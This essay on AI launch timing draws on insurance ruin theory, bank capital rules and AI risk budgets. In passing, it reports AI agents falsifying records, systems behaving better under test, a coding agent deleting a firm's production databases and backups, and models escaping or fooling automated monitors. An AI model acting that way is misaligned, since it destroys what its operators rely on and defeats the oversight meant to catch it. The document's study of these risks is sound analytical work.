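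He also models a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date. A system with a 10 percent risk is 18 times as likely to pass a single test as one with a 95 percent risk, but only 12.5 percent more likely to pass than one with a 20 percent risk. Such tests can expose a terrible system, but they can hardly distinguish a fairly dangerous one from a somewhat dangerous one. Using them also means assuming that the system does not behave better under test, which is hard to rely on when agents falsify records, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

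The case for pausing late also has a weakness. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that whatever researchers learn during a late pause cannot protect the systems built before it. An early pause also has a smaller downside than it seems to, because computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples every year, a laboratory that would have needed half its computers for a research path can start a year late, follow the same path with an eighth of them, and put the rest into safety. Gan's argument is strongest if lessons from weak systems still apply to strong ones, which Bostrom doubts.

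Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom worries that one might come too early and discredit later calls for a pause, push the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving meanwhile, progress could be explosive once the pause ended. He therefore prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up part of its lead, since it ends when a rival catches up. He admits that present leads are a few months, which would not leave much time.

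### Each person's death or everyone's

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations to later work. He says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. Critics think the restriction to people now alive determines the paper's result.

One reader pointed to a footnote that allows P to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose someone offered to kill 97 percent of people for certain and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average person would gain, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42 years, so the simple calculation favors this offer just as it favors a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. Most people would find the offer monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should find the 97 percent risk even worse, because the 3 percent who survived the certain killing could have children.

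Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The reader answered that the same comparison applies to the later models at whatever risk remains when they favor launching. That seems right for any model that counts only the years of people now alive, since it gives the same score to six people who each play Russian roulette and to six who all live or die on a single pull of the trigger.

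The two standards lead to very different launch dates. If the risk of a launch is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, the best wait for people now alive is about 9 years by Bostrom's formula. The risk at launch is then 32 percent, and they live an average of 774 more years. If the aim is to preserve humanity, and the background hazard of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 64 years, when the risk of a launch is 2 percent. Waiting 64 years rather than 9 raises humanity's chance of survival from 68 to 92 percent, but the average person now alive can expect only about 312 more years, because most would die before the launch.

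Few people hold either view in its pure form. The reader who came up with the 97 percent offer also considered a case where people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In this example, even this modest sacrifice means they would wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the launch risk they should accept would fall from 32 to 16 percent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the omission more harshly in *Full speed ahead!*, arguing that the paper counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want, including that humanity should continue. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban, is too much to ask, but he wants a solid majority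 of the world's population to agree before anybody builds a superintelligence. Surgery is different because the patient decides for himself and nobody else dies if the operation fails.

Bostrom defends the paper as one part of a larger view that should also include the interests of future generations. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant ones. They do, but spending less on future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any will exist, and governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries.

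### When the danger continues after the launch

Binder's formula assumes that a successful launch ends all risk. Suppose it leaves a yearly hazard of extinction h₁, perhaps from the superintelligence itself or from rivals who build others. If every year of human existence has the same value, the best moment to launch is when

P = (h − h₁)/(h + k).

The table is based on a background hazard of 1 percent a year and a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent each year.

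| Yearly hazard after a successful launch | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 7.8% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 15 |
| 0.9% | 0.9% | 30 |
| 1% or more | no level | never |

A launch that leaves the world as dangerous as before can be worthwhile only if it makes life better. If each year afterwards is q times as good, h₁/q replaces h₁ in the formula. If life is twice as good, for example, a continuing hazard of 1 percent has the same effect as one of 0.5 percent.

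A continuing hazard also weakens the case for launching from the point of view of people alive today. If a successful launch left everyone with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction on top of the 0.07 percent death rate, they could expect about 93 more years instead of 1,400. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth accepting would drop from 97 percent to 57 percent.

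Gan goes further and treats AI as having both kinds of risk from the start. Each month a powerful model is in use adds state hazard, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Each advance to a stronger model adds step hazard, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. Halting training stops the step hazard for now, but models already in use continue to add state hazard.

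Gan uses an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, of a 75 percent chance of losing control if developers go at full speed for 18 months. If half of the accumulated hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, the chance would rise to 87.5 percent if developers took 36 months over the same advances without learning anything. They would need to use the extra time to cut the hazard by a third just to get back to 75 percent, and halving it would bring the chance down to 65 percent.

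## Ruin theory and capital rules in insurance and banking

An insurer's chance of ruin also grows the longer it operates, because a run of claims could bankrupt it in any month. Insurers and banks accept this continuing risk, but they calculate the chance of ruin, hold enough capital to keep it low, and answer to outside supervisors who check the calculations. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg published the first version of the calculation in 1903, and the mathematician Harald Cramér republished his work in the 1930s.

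### An insurer's balance

In the Cramér–Lundberg model, a company starts with capital u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and their sizes are independent of one another, with an average of μ. After t years the company's balance is

U(t) = u + ct − (the sum of all claims so far),

and ruin comes the first time the balance falls below zero. This is the gambler's random walk, except that the wins arrive as a steady income and the losses vary in size.

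Claims cost λμ a year on average, and premiums exceed this cost by a margin of ρ = c/(λμ) − 1. If there is no margin, ruin is certain, as it is for a gambler without an edge who never stops. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* proves this and the main results for companies with a margin. Yamazato (2014), in *Non-life Insurance Mathematics*, shows that a company with no starting capital is ruined with probability 1/(1 + ρ), whatever the distribution of its claim sizes. At a 20 percent margin that probability is 83 percent, so even a profitable insurer needs a reserve.

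Lundberg's bound limits the chance of ruin for a company that has one:

chance of ruin ≤ e^(−Ru).

If Y is the size of a single claim, R is the positive number that satisfies

λ × (E[e^(RY)] − 1) = cR,

where E stands for the expected value. The proof follows the quantity e^(−RU) as the balance U changes. It starts at e^(−Ru) and is more than 1 at the moment of ruin, when U is negative. The equation for R ensures that the quantity neither rises nor falls on average. If ruin were more likely than e^(−Ru), the ruined cases alone would pull the average above its starting value, which is impossible.

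The simplest example has exponentially distributed claims with an average of 1, so the chance of a claim larger than x is e^(−x). R is then ρ/(1 + ρ), or one sixth at a 20 percent margin. If a company has capital equal to 20 average claims, its chance of ever being ruined is at most e^(−20/6), or 3.6 percent. The exact formula for exponential claims, e^(−Ru)/(1 + ρ), gives 3.0 percent.

Each additional 4.2 units of capital halves the chance of ruin. The margin matters as much. With capital of 20, the chance of ruin is 15 percent at a 10 percent margin and 0.24 percent at a 40 percent margin. These figures assume that the company keeps its profits. If it paid its shareholders everything above 20, it would be certain to go bust eventually, like the gambler who spends all his winnings above a hundred units.

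### When one claim is enough

When claims are exponentially distributed, ruin develops gradually. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* reweights the probabilities so that ruin becomes certain, which also gives the typical path to ruin. In the example, a company that fails has usually gone through about a hundred claims that came 20 percent faster than normal and were 20 percent larger, so its managers would have had time to raise premiums or find more capital.

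If claims have a fat tail, no R satisfies Lundberg's equation, because the average of e^(RY) is infinite, and the bound disappears. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) sets the two cases side by side. For large u, the chance of ruin with light-tailed claims shrinks in proportion to e^(−Ru). With fat-tailed claims it is about

λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ P(Y > z) dz, taken from u upwards,

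and the integral shrinks only as slowly as the tail itself.

Throughout the table, the average claim is 1 and the margin is 20 percent. The probability that a fat-tailed claim exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)².

| Chance of ever going bust | Capital needed, exponential claims | Capital needed, fat-tailed claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 27 | roughly 560 |
| 0.1 percent | 40 | about 5,100 |
| 0.01 percent | 54 | about 50,000 |

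To make ruin ten times less likely, the first company needs about 14 more units of capital, while the second needs about ten times as much capital as before. Jef Teugels made a similar comparison in a 1982 lecture to actuaries, *Large Claims in Insurance Mathematics*. If claims used up half of premium income, keeping the chance of ruin to 1 percent took a reserve of 7.9 with exponential claims and 69.4 with fat-tailed ones.

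A company can learn little from ordinary years about whether some of its claims have a fat tail. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026), a study prompted by lawsuits over long-lasting industrial chemicals, calculates the chance of ruin over ten periods at a margin of about 19 percent. With no capital, the chance is 45 percent if all claims are exponentially distributed and 47 percent if some have a fat tail. With a capital of 20, the chances are 12 and 15 percent. They differ greatly only at a capital of 100, where they are 0.023 and 0.13 percent, but ruin is then too rare in either case for anyone to have seen it often.

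An insurer with fat-tailed claims also reaches ruin differently: it looks healthy until a single claim destroys it. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) explains the principle of one large jump, under which the total of many fat-tailed claims is very large about as often as the biggest single claim is. Zachary (2004), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, gives a proof for the random walk that models an insurer's losses.

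Selling more policies is a weak defence against ruin. *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) counts a company as ruined if its largest claim exceeds its entire premium income. In one case, the chance of ruin does not tend to zero however many policies the company sells. Where it does, it falls only as a power of the number of policies.

Reinsurance, in which one insurer pays another to take over part of its claims, works better. If a reinsurer pays the part of each claim above a fixed amount M, the first insurer's claims have no tail beyond M, so Lundberg's bound applies again. Teugels asked actuaries what they meant by a large claim. One told him that large claims did not exist because his company reinsured its dangerous portfolios, which it identified by watching for large claims.

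Teugels proposed an earlier warning, in which a company estimates the tail exponent of its claims each time a claim breaks the previous record. An exponent of 1 or less means that the average claim is infinite. If the true exponent were 4, the estimate from the first record would fall below 1 only 1.8 percent of the time, and the estimates from the first two records would both do so 0.17 percent of the time. Two such estimates in a row are therefore a good reason to buy reinsurance before the year ends. The method is less reliable when the true exponent is only slightly above 1. If it is 1.5, the first record gives a false alarm 22 percent of the time.

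Reinsurance transfers an insurer's extreme losses to a reinsurer, which must be able to survive them. European rules let an insurer count reinsurance when calculating its required capital only if it also allows for the risk that the reinsurer will not pay.

### Capital for a bad year

The European Union set up Solvency II, its regime for insurers, through *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Article 101, as given in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, requires capital equal to the value-at-risk at a 99.5 percent confidence level over one year. This is the loss that an insurer has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding in that year. The article covers "all quantifiable risks," including those of the business the insurer expects to write over the next twelve months.

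An insurer that sat exactly at this limit every year would have a 39 percent chance of failing within a century (1 − 0.995^100). That is a high risk of ruin, but the standard is meant for companies, and when one fails, others could take on its customers. Among a thousand such insurers, about five would fail in an average year.

Supervisors also step in before an insurer runs out of money, once its capital falls below the main requirement. Their measures become more severe as the capital approaches a second, lower floor. This floor corresponds to an 85 percent chance of surviving the year and lies between 25 and 45 percent of the main requirement. If capital falls below it, the supervisor can withdraw the insurer's licence.

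The Basel Committee, a body of supervisors from many countries, sets the standards for banks. Its 2005 paper *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* divides loan losses into two parts. Banks expect some borrowers to default every year and cover that cost through interest and provisions. Capital is for the years when losses rise far above the average. The committee sets it so that credit losses exceed a bank's capital once in a thousand years on average, a confidence level of 99.9 percent. At that rate, a bank has a 9.5 percent chance of failing within a century.

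The committee chose such a high level partly because banks' estimates and its own model could be wrong, so the true frequency of failure may well be higher than one in a thousand. It also decided not to require enough capital for a bank to survive losing its entire loan book in one year, because it considers such a loss so unlikely that holding capital against it would be inefficient.

The size of the buffer depends heavily on how often borrowers default together. The model links all borrowers to one common factor, which stands for the state of the economy. Let d be the share of loans that default in an average year and r the correlation between borrowers. In the worst year out of a thousand, the share that defaults is

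D = N[(G(d) + √r × G(0.999)) / √(1 − r)],

where N gives the probability that a standard bell curve falls below a value, and G reverses N. The capital requirement is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover, multiplied by D − d, with an adjustment for the length of the loan. The table shows D for loans of which 1 percent default in an average year.

| Correlation between borrowers | Defaults in the worst year out of a thousand |
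|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4% (the committee's value for credit cards and similar loans) | 4% |
| 15% (its value for home mortgages) | 11% |
| 19% (its value for large companies with this default rate) | 14% |
| 50% | 42% |

The Basel Committee does not let banks choose the correlation. Supervisors estimated it from their own records of defaults and losses, and for household loans also from the amounts of capital that large banks held. The committee also requires banks to run stress tests to check whether they could withstand hypothetical harmful events. Its *IRB approach*, the current version of the rules, still has risk-weight functions of this kind for loans to companies, governments, banks and households.

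Value-at-risk measures how often losses pass a threshold, not how far they go beyond it. A bank with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing slightly more than its capital gets the same score as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a hundred times as much. In 2016 the committee therefore changed its measure of market risk, the danger that a bank's trading positions lose value, from value-at-risk to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. If losses follow a bell curve, the change makes almost no difference, because expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and the old 99 percent threshold was 2.33. For fat-tailed losses with an exponent of 2, however, expected shortfall is twice the 97.5 percent threshold, and it grows without limit as the exponent falls towards 1.

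Supervisors also prepare for the failures that capital does not prevent. After the 2008 crisis, the United States made its largest banks write plans for winding themselves up without a public rescue, and the European Union made its authorities draw up similar plans. These plans are meant to let the financial system survive a bank's ruin.

### Two failures of correlation

The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, included Robert Merton, whose 1974 model of default is the basis of Basel's formula. The fund bet that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. Because the expected gain on each bet was small, it borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it had a little under $5 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion in assets, so a 4 percent fall in the value of the assets would have wiped out its capital.

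The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management relied on holding many different bets across many countries. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, and frightened investors everywhere sold risky bonds and bought safe ones. The price gap between the two widened in almost every market at once. The fund lost over 40 percent of its capital that month and most of the rest in September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then brought its main lenders together, and fourteen of them put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

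If a fund holds twenty equal, independent bets, their combined result varies 4.5 times as much as that of a single bet. If the correlation between the bets rises to 50 percent, the combined result varies 14.5 times as much, even though no single bet has become riskier. A loss that was four standard deviations from the average, with a chance of 1 in 32,000, is then only 1.2 standard deviations away, with a chance of 1 in 9.

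American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, failed in 2008 because of a unit that sold credit default swaps, contracts that promise to pay the buyer if a bond defaults. AIG had sold them on hundreds of billions of dollars of securities, tens of billions of which depended on American mortgages. Its managers thought the chance of having to pay was close to nil and set aside almost nothing. The mortgage securities pooled loans from all over the country, which was supposed to make them safe, but when house prices fell nationally, borrowers in different states defaulted together.

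AIG ran out of cash before most of the losses arrived. The contracts obliged it to hand over collateral if the market price of the securities fell or if rating agencies downgraded AIG, and both happened. Models of eventual defaults did not account for these immediate demands for cash. On September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

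State regulators supervised AIG's insurance subsidiaries and their reserves. Credit default swaps did not legally count as insurance, so those rules did not cover the unit that sold them, although it was doing much the same business. Similarly, in July 2026, the guardrails on OpenAI's public products were not running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

In the Cramér–Lundberg model, a balance below zero is final. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* allows an insurer to stay below zero for a time. AIG and the hedge fund avoided bankruptcy because others were willing to put in money, but humanity has no outside lender.

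### What an AI developer could borrow

For an AI developer, the equivalent of capital is whatever absorbs a failure before it becomes irreversible. This could be an older, well-understood model to fall back on, staff who are free to investigate, or computers that a runaway system cannot reach. These reserves are most useful against dangers that build up through many small failures, as losses from exponentially distributed claims do, because they give the developer time to notice. They do little against a sudden takeover, which would resemble a single very large claim from a fat-tailed distribution, arriving without warning.

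The supervisors' ladder would be easier to copy. Its measures begin when the buffer runs low, long before ruin, and the supervisor applies them rather than the company. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, but it decided itself when to stop and restart. A rule modelled on the insurers' would set out in advance which containment failures lead to which restrictions, and give an outside body the power to impose them. The buffer would be hard to measure, because an insurer can count its capital but nobody can yet say how much protection a laboratory's remaining safeguards provide.

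Stress tests avoid part of this difficulty because they need no probabilities. A supervisor could tell a developer to assume that its most capable model is trying to escape and that the monitoring system has failed, and then ask what would stop the model. The same exercise shows whether safeguards depend on each other. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred attempts, independently, all three fail together once in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared weakness disables all of them, such as reliance on automated monitors that the model can fool, the risk is about a thousand times higher. The crises of 1998 and 2008 are strong reasons to let outsiders set the correlation assumption, as the Basel Committee does for banks.

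Supervision would have to cover internal research as well as products. Otherwise, risk could build up in the part that nobody inspects, as it did at AIG.

These percentages do not transfer to the risk of extinction by AI. When an insurer fails, its competitors and the courts remain, and in many countries a guarantee fund pays its customers, so society can accept a few failures a year in exchange for cheaper insurance. Insurers also have records of thousands of claims, and the Basel Committee had databases of defaults, from which to estimate how large losses could be in a bad year. Even with those records, the hedge fund and AIG got their correlations badly wrong. Solvency II covers quantifiable risks, and nobody has the data to quantify the risk of extinction by AI in the same way. No reserve could pay for extinction either, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

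### How insurers treat AI

Insurers do have to decide whether to cover the smaller harms. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they might cover a loss that AI had caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that insurers are now ending it. In January 2026 Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, released forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

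According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase, though it had no plans to apply the exclusions immediately.

In July 2026, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that a think-tank had found a divided market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers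 had not checked their cover, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

Cyber insurers have moved the other way, and several now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI and payments that employees make after instructions from a deepfake, a convincing imitation of a real person. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Most cyber policies are also written on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the firm's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Such a policy might not pay for that loss, because nobody had broken in. An AI system's mistakes become less likely to fit the policy wording as the system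 can do more without supervision.

Many AI losses are still insured. The law firm Jones Day expects existing liability policies to cover accidents involving self-driving vehicles, and employment policies to cover discrimination by hiring software (*“A-Eye” On Coverage*, 2026). It adds that insurers are starting to sell separate AI policies, as they did for pollution and cyberattacks after excluding those. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says they are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). She has a commercial interest in the shortage of coverage, but the filings also suggest that exclusions are growing faster.

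Insurers worry most about correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a mistake in one widely used model. Many businesses rely on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so their losses would not be independent. Some cyber insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. These exclusions protect insurers' reserves but do not reduce the hazard, which remains with customers who may not know that they are exposed to it.

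Some scholars think governments should fill the gap, and they usually cite American nuclear power as the precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each operator to buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that amount. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, and Cristian Trout proposed a compulsory government scheme that would cover catastrophic losses and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risk, and the fees could pay for safety research.

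Such a scheme could compensate the victims of disasters too large for private insurers. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so only the fee would matter, because it would make developers pay in advance for the risk they impose on others. If the government counted each death as a loss of $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries, the fair fee for a system with a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people would be $8 trillion. That is far more than any developer could pay, so the scheme would amount to a ban. At a chance of one in a million, the fee would be $8 billion, which the largest companies could afford. Whether developers could afford the fee would depend almost entirely on the estimated probability.

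Weil proposes a way to avoid setting the whole fee in advance. Because nobody could collect damages after an extinction, he would let courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophic, in proportion to the danger they revealed. A developer's insurer would then have a reason to watch for near misses and charge more after each one. Courts would still have to judge how close each accident came to catastrophe, which nobody can yet calculate for an AI takeover.

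## Risk limits for AI developers

A government could limit the risk that developers impose on others instead of charging them for it, much as European insurance rules limit an insurer's chance of insolvency to 0.5 percent a year. It would choose a total chance of ruin that people will tolerate and divide it among all the exposures.

### A budget for ruin

Suppose a government tolerates a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years. If the risk p is the same every year, (1 − p)^100 has to equal 0.99, so p is about 1 in 10,000. If developers launch 20 frontier models a year (models at least as capable as the best existing ones), each launch can carry a risk of about 1 in 200,000. This limit is low enough whether or not the risks are independent, because the chance that at least one launch causes extinction can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

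A limit on the risk from each launch does not work without a limit on the total risk. If the number of launches rose to 200 a year and each was at the limit, the yearly hazard would be 1 in 1,000 and the risk over a century 9.5 percent. A developer could also split one large advance into ten small ones and claim the full allowance for each. Under a yearly total, ten times as many launches would each get a tenth of the allowance.

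The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an eleven-week study by METR, which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If advances of the same size carry the same risk, a limit on the risk from each advance now allows nearly twice as much risk a year as it did before October 2025.

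A model can also cause harm while it is in use, including inside the company that built it. If the government reserved half of the risk budget for this, each launch would be allowed a risk of 1 in 400,000. Company rules cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

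The government would also have to decide what happens when the century ends. If it allowed another 1 percent every hundred years, the total risk over 10,000 years would be 63 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent forever, it could allow 0.5 percent in the first century, 0.25 percent in the second and so on. It could also assign most of the allowed risk to one exceptionally dangerous launch, but then the other launches would have to be even safer.

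### Dividing the budget among rivals

Suppose six companies build frontier models and each treats a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year as its own. Their combined risk of unrecoverable catastrophe over a century is 5.8 percent. Splitting the limit equally would give each company 1 in 60,000 a year, but they would need to know how many competitors they had, and a seventh company would put the total over the limit. A cautious company could assume there will be twenty companies and take a twentieth of the limit. That helps only if the others are cautious too, since a rival can take the share it leaves unused.

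A single company can also make the others' restraint nearly irrelevant. If five companies each keep their risk of catastrophe to 1 in 60,000 a year and a sixth runs a risk of 1 in 100, the total risk over a century is 64 percent, almost all of it from the sixth. Voluntary limits therefore work least well for the developers who run the largest risks, because they have the least reason to sign. Somebody has to allocate the risk budget and enforce it, which across borders requires an agreement between governments.

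### How much risk people have proposed to allow

The 1 percent figure is only an example, and it is very lenient by the standards of other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects some of those standards. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours.

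The budget allows the same yearly risk as the British limit for an unacceptable risk, but it would apply to all eight billion people at once. That amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths a year, not counting people not yet born.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept only a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion chance of extinction. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, instead gives Russell's meltdown figure as 1 in a million a year.

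Russell's multiple implies a present risk of about 0.1 percent a year, equivalent to a 10 percent risk spread over a century. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at 10 percent, according to the 2025 article. Elon Musk has said 20 percent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 25 percent. If Pichai's 10 percent risk were concentrated in one decade instead, the annual risk from AI would be one million to ten million times Russell's limit.

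The comparison with reactors would support an even lower limit. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would be 800,000 times as bad, counting only people now alive. Russell makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter. However, advanced AI might bring far larger benefits than one reactor, and might remove other dangers. If the background hazard is high enough, the best date for a launch can come while its risk is still several percent. Russell leaves the choice to governments, and NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* quotes him asking them to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

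### Where expert estimates fall

The table lists the 2023 forecasts of extinction by AI that Mandel summarizes and Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, each spread evenly over the years it covers.

| Estimate | Yearly hazard | Compared with the budget of 1 in 10,000 | Compared with Russell's 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | half | 5,000 times |
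| Median AI expert, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,500 | 4 times | 40,000 times |
| Hubinger, over 10% in a decade | over 1 in 100 | over 100 times | over 1 million times |

Every estimate in the table is far above Russell's limit, so a regulator applying that limit would not need to choose among them. Whether the risk is within the 1 percent budget depends entirely on which estimate the regulator uses. The two medians also predate every model now in use, and both groups may have changed their estimates since.

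If the risk comes from a single launch, the yearly figures are misleading. A 3 percent risk taken once would use up 300 years of the budget, and a 0.38 percent risk would use up 38 years.

### Thresholds and verbal ratings

Developers do not work with budgets like this. Most have safety policies based on capability thresholds, which require the company to add certain safeguards if a model can do something dangerous, such as give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies are meant to keep risk at "an acceptable level."

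Koessler and colleagues explain why companies prefer capability thresholds to risk limits. Companies can test what a model is able to do, but estimates of the resulting harm are still highly unreliable. A company that had to stay below a stated probability would also have a reason to produce low estimates. However, a stated limit makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is too much, then traces the routes from a capability to harm, and finally sets the capability threshold and its safeguards at the level that should keep the risk below the limit. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in this indirect way. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

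Without that first step, nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place or add up the risk from several models that each fall just short of it.

Anthropic rates risk in words in its published assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats an earlier finding that a related model, Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk," meaning little danger from the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In an earlier report, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage as "very low but not negligible." The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes separate claims, including that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated."

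Those words are too vague to compare with the budget. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60 percent and, as a worst case, every such model would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent, the risk is 0.4 percent, or 800 times the allowance for one launch. If it means 1 in 10,000, the risk is 8 times the allowance. Both figures would be lower if they counted only extinction, since some of these catastrophes would fall short of it. The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately but rates harm from both as "likely to be mitigated." A rule meant to prevent ruin would set a much higher standard for the irreversible ones.

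Outsiders can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and its August report lists updated ones for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

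### Promises to stop

A risk limit also needs a consequence for exceeding it. Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes the change in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

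The new condition makes the tolerated risk depend on how close the race is. The promise lapses when a rival is just behind, which is also when developers have the least time to check their work and the hazard is therefore probably highest. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful developer. This can be true, but the argument is about total risk, and a company would need to estimate that total to know when the argument applies.

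eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety rules. OpenAI paused again in September, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, which makes them better evidence of caution than a rating, though both came only after incidents.

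The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed on September 29, adds outside scrutiny. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. None of the layers sets a level of risk, so an auditor can find that the controls work as the company intended without assessing whether they are sufficient.

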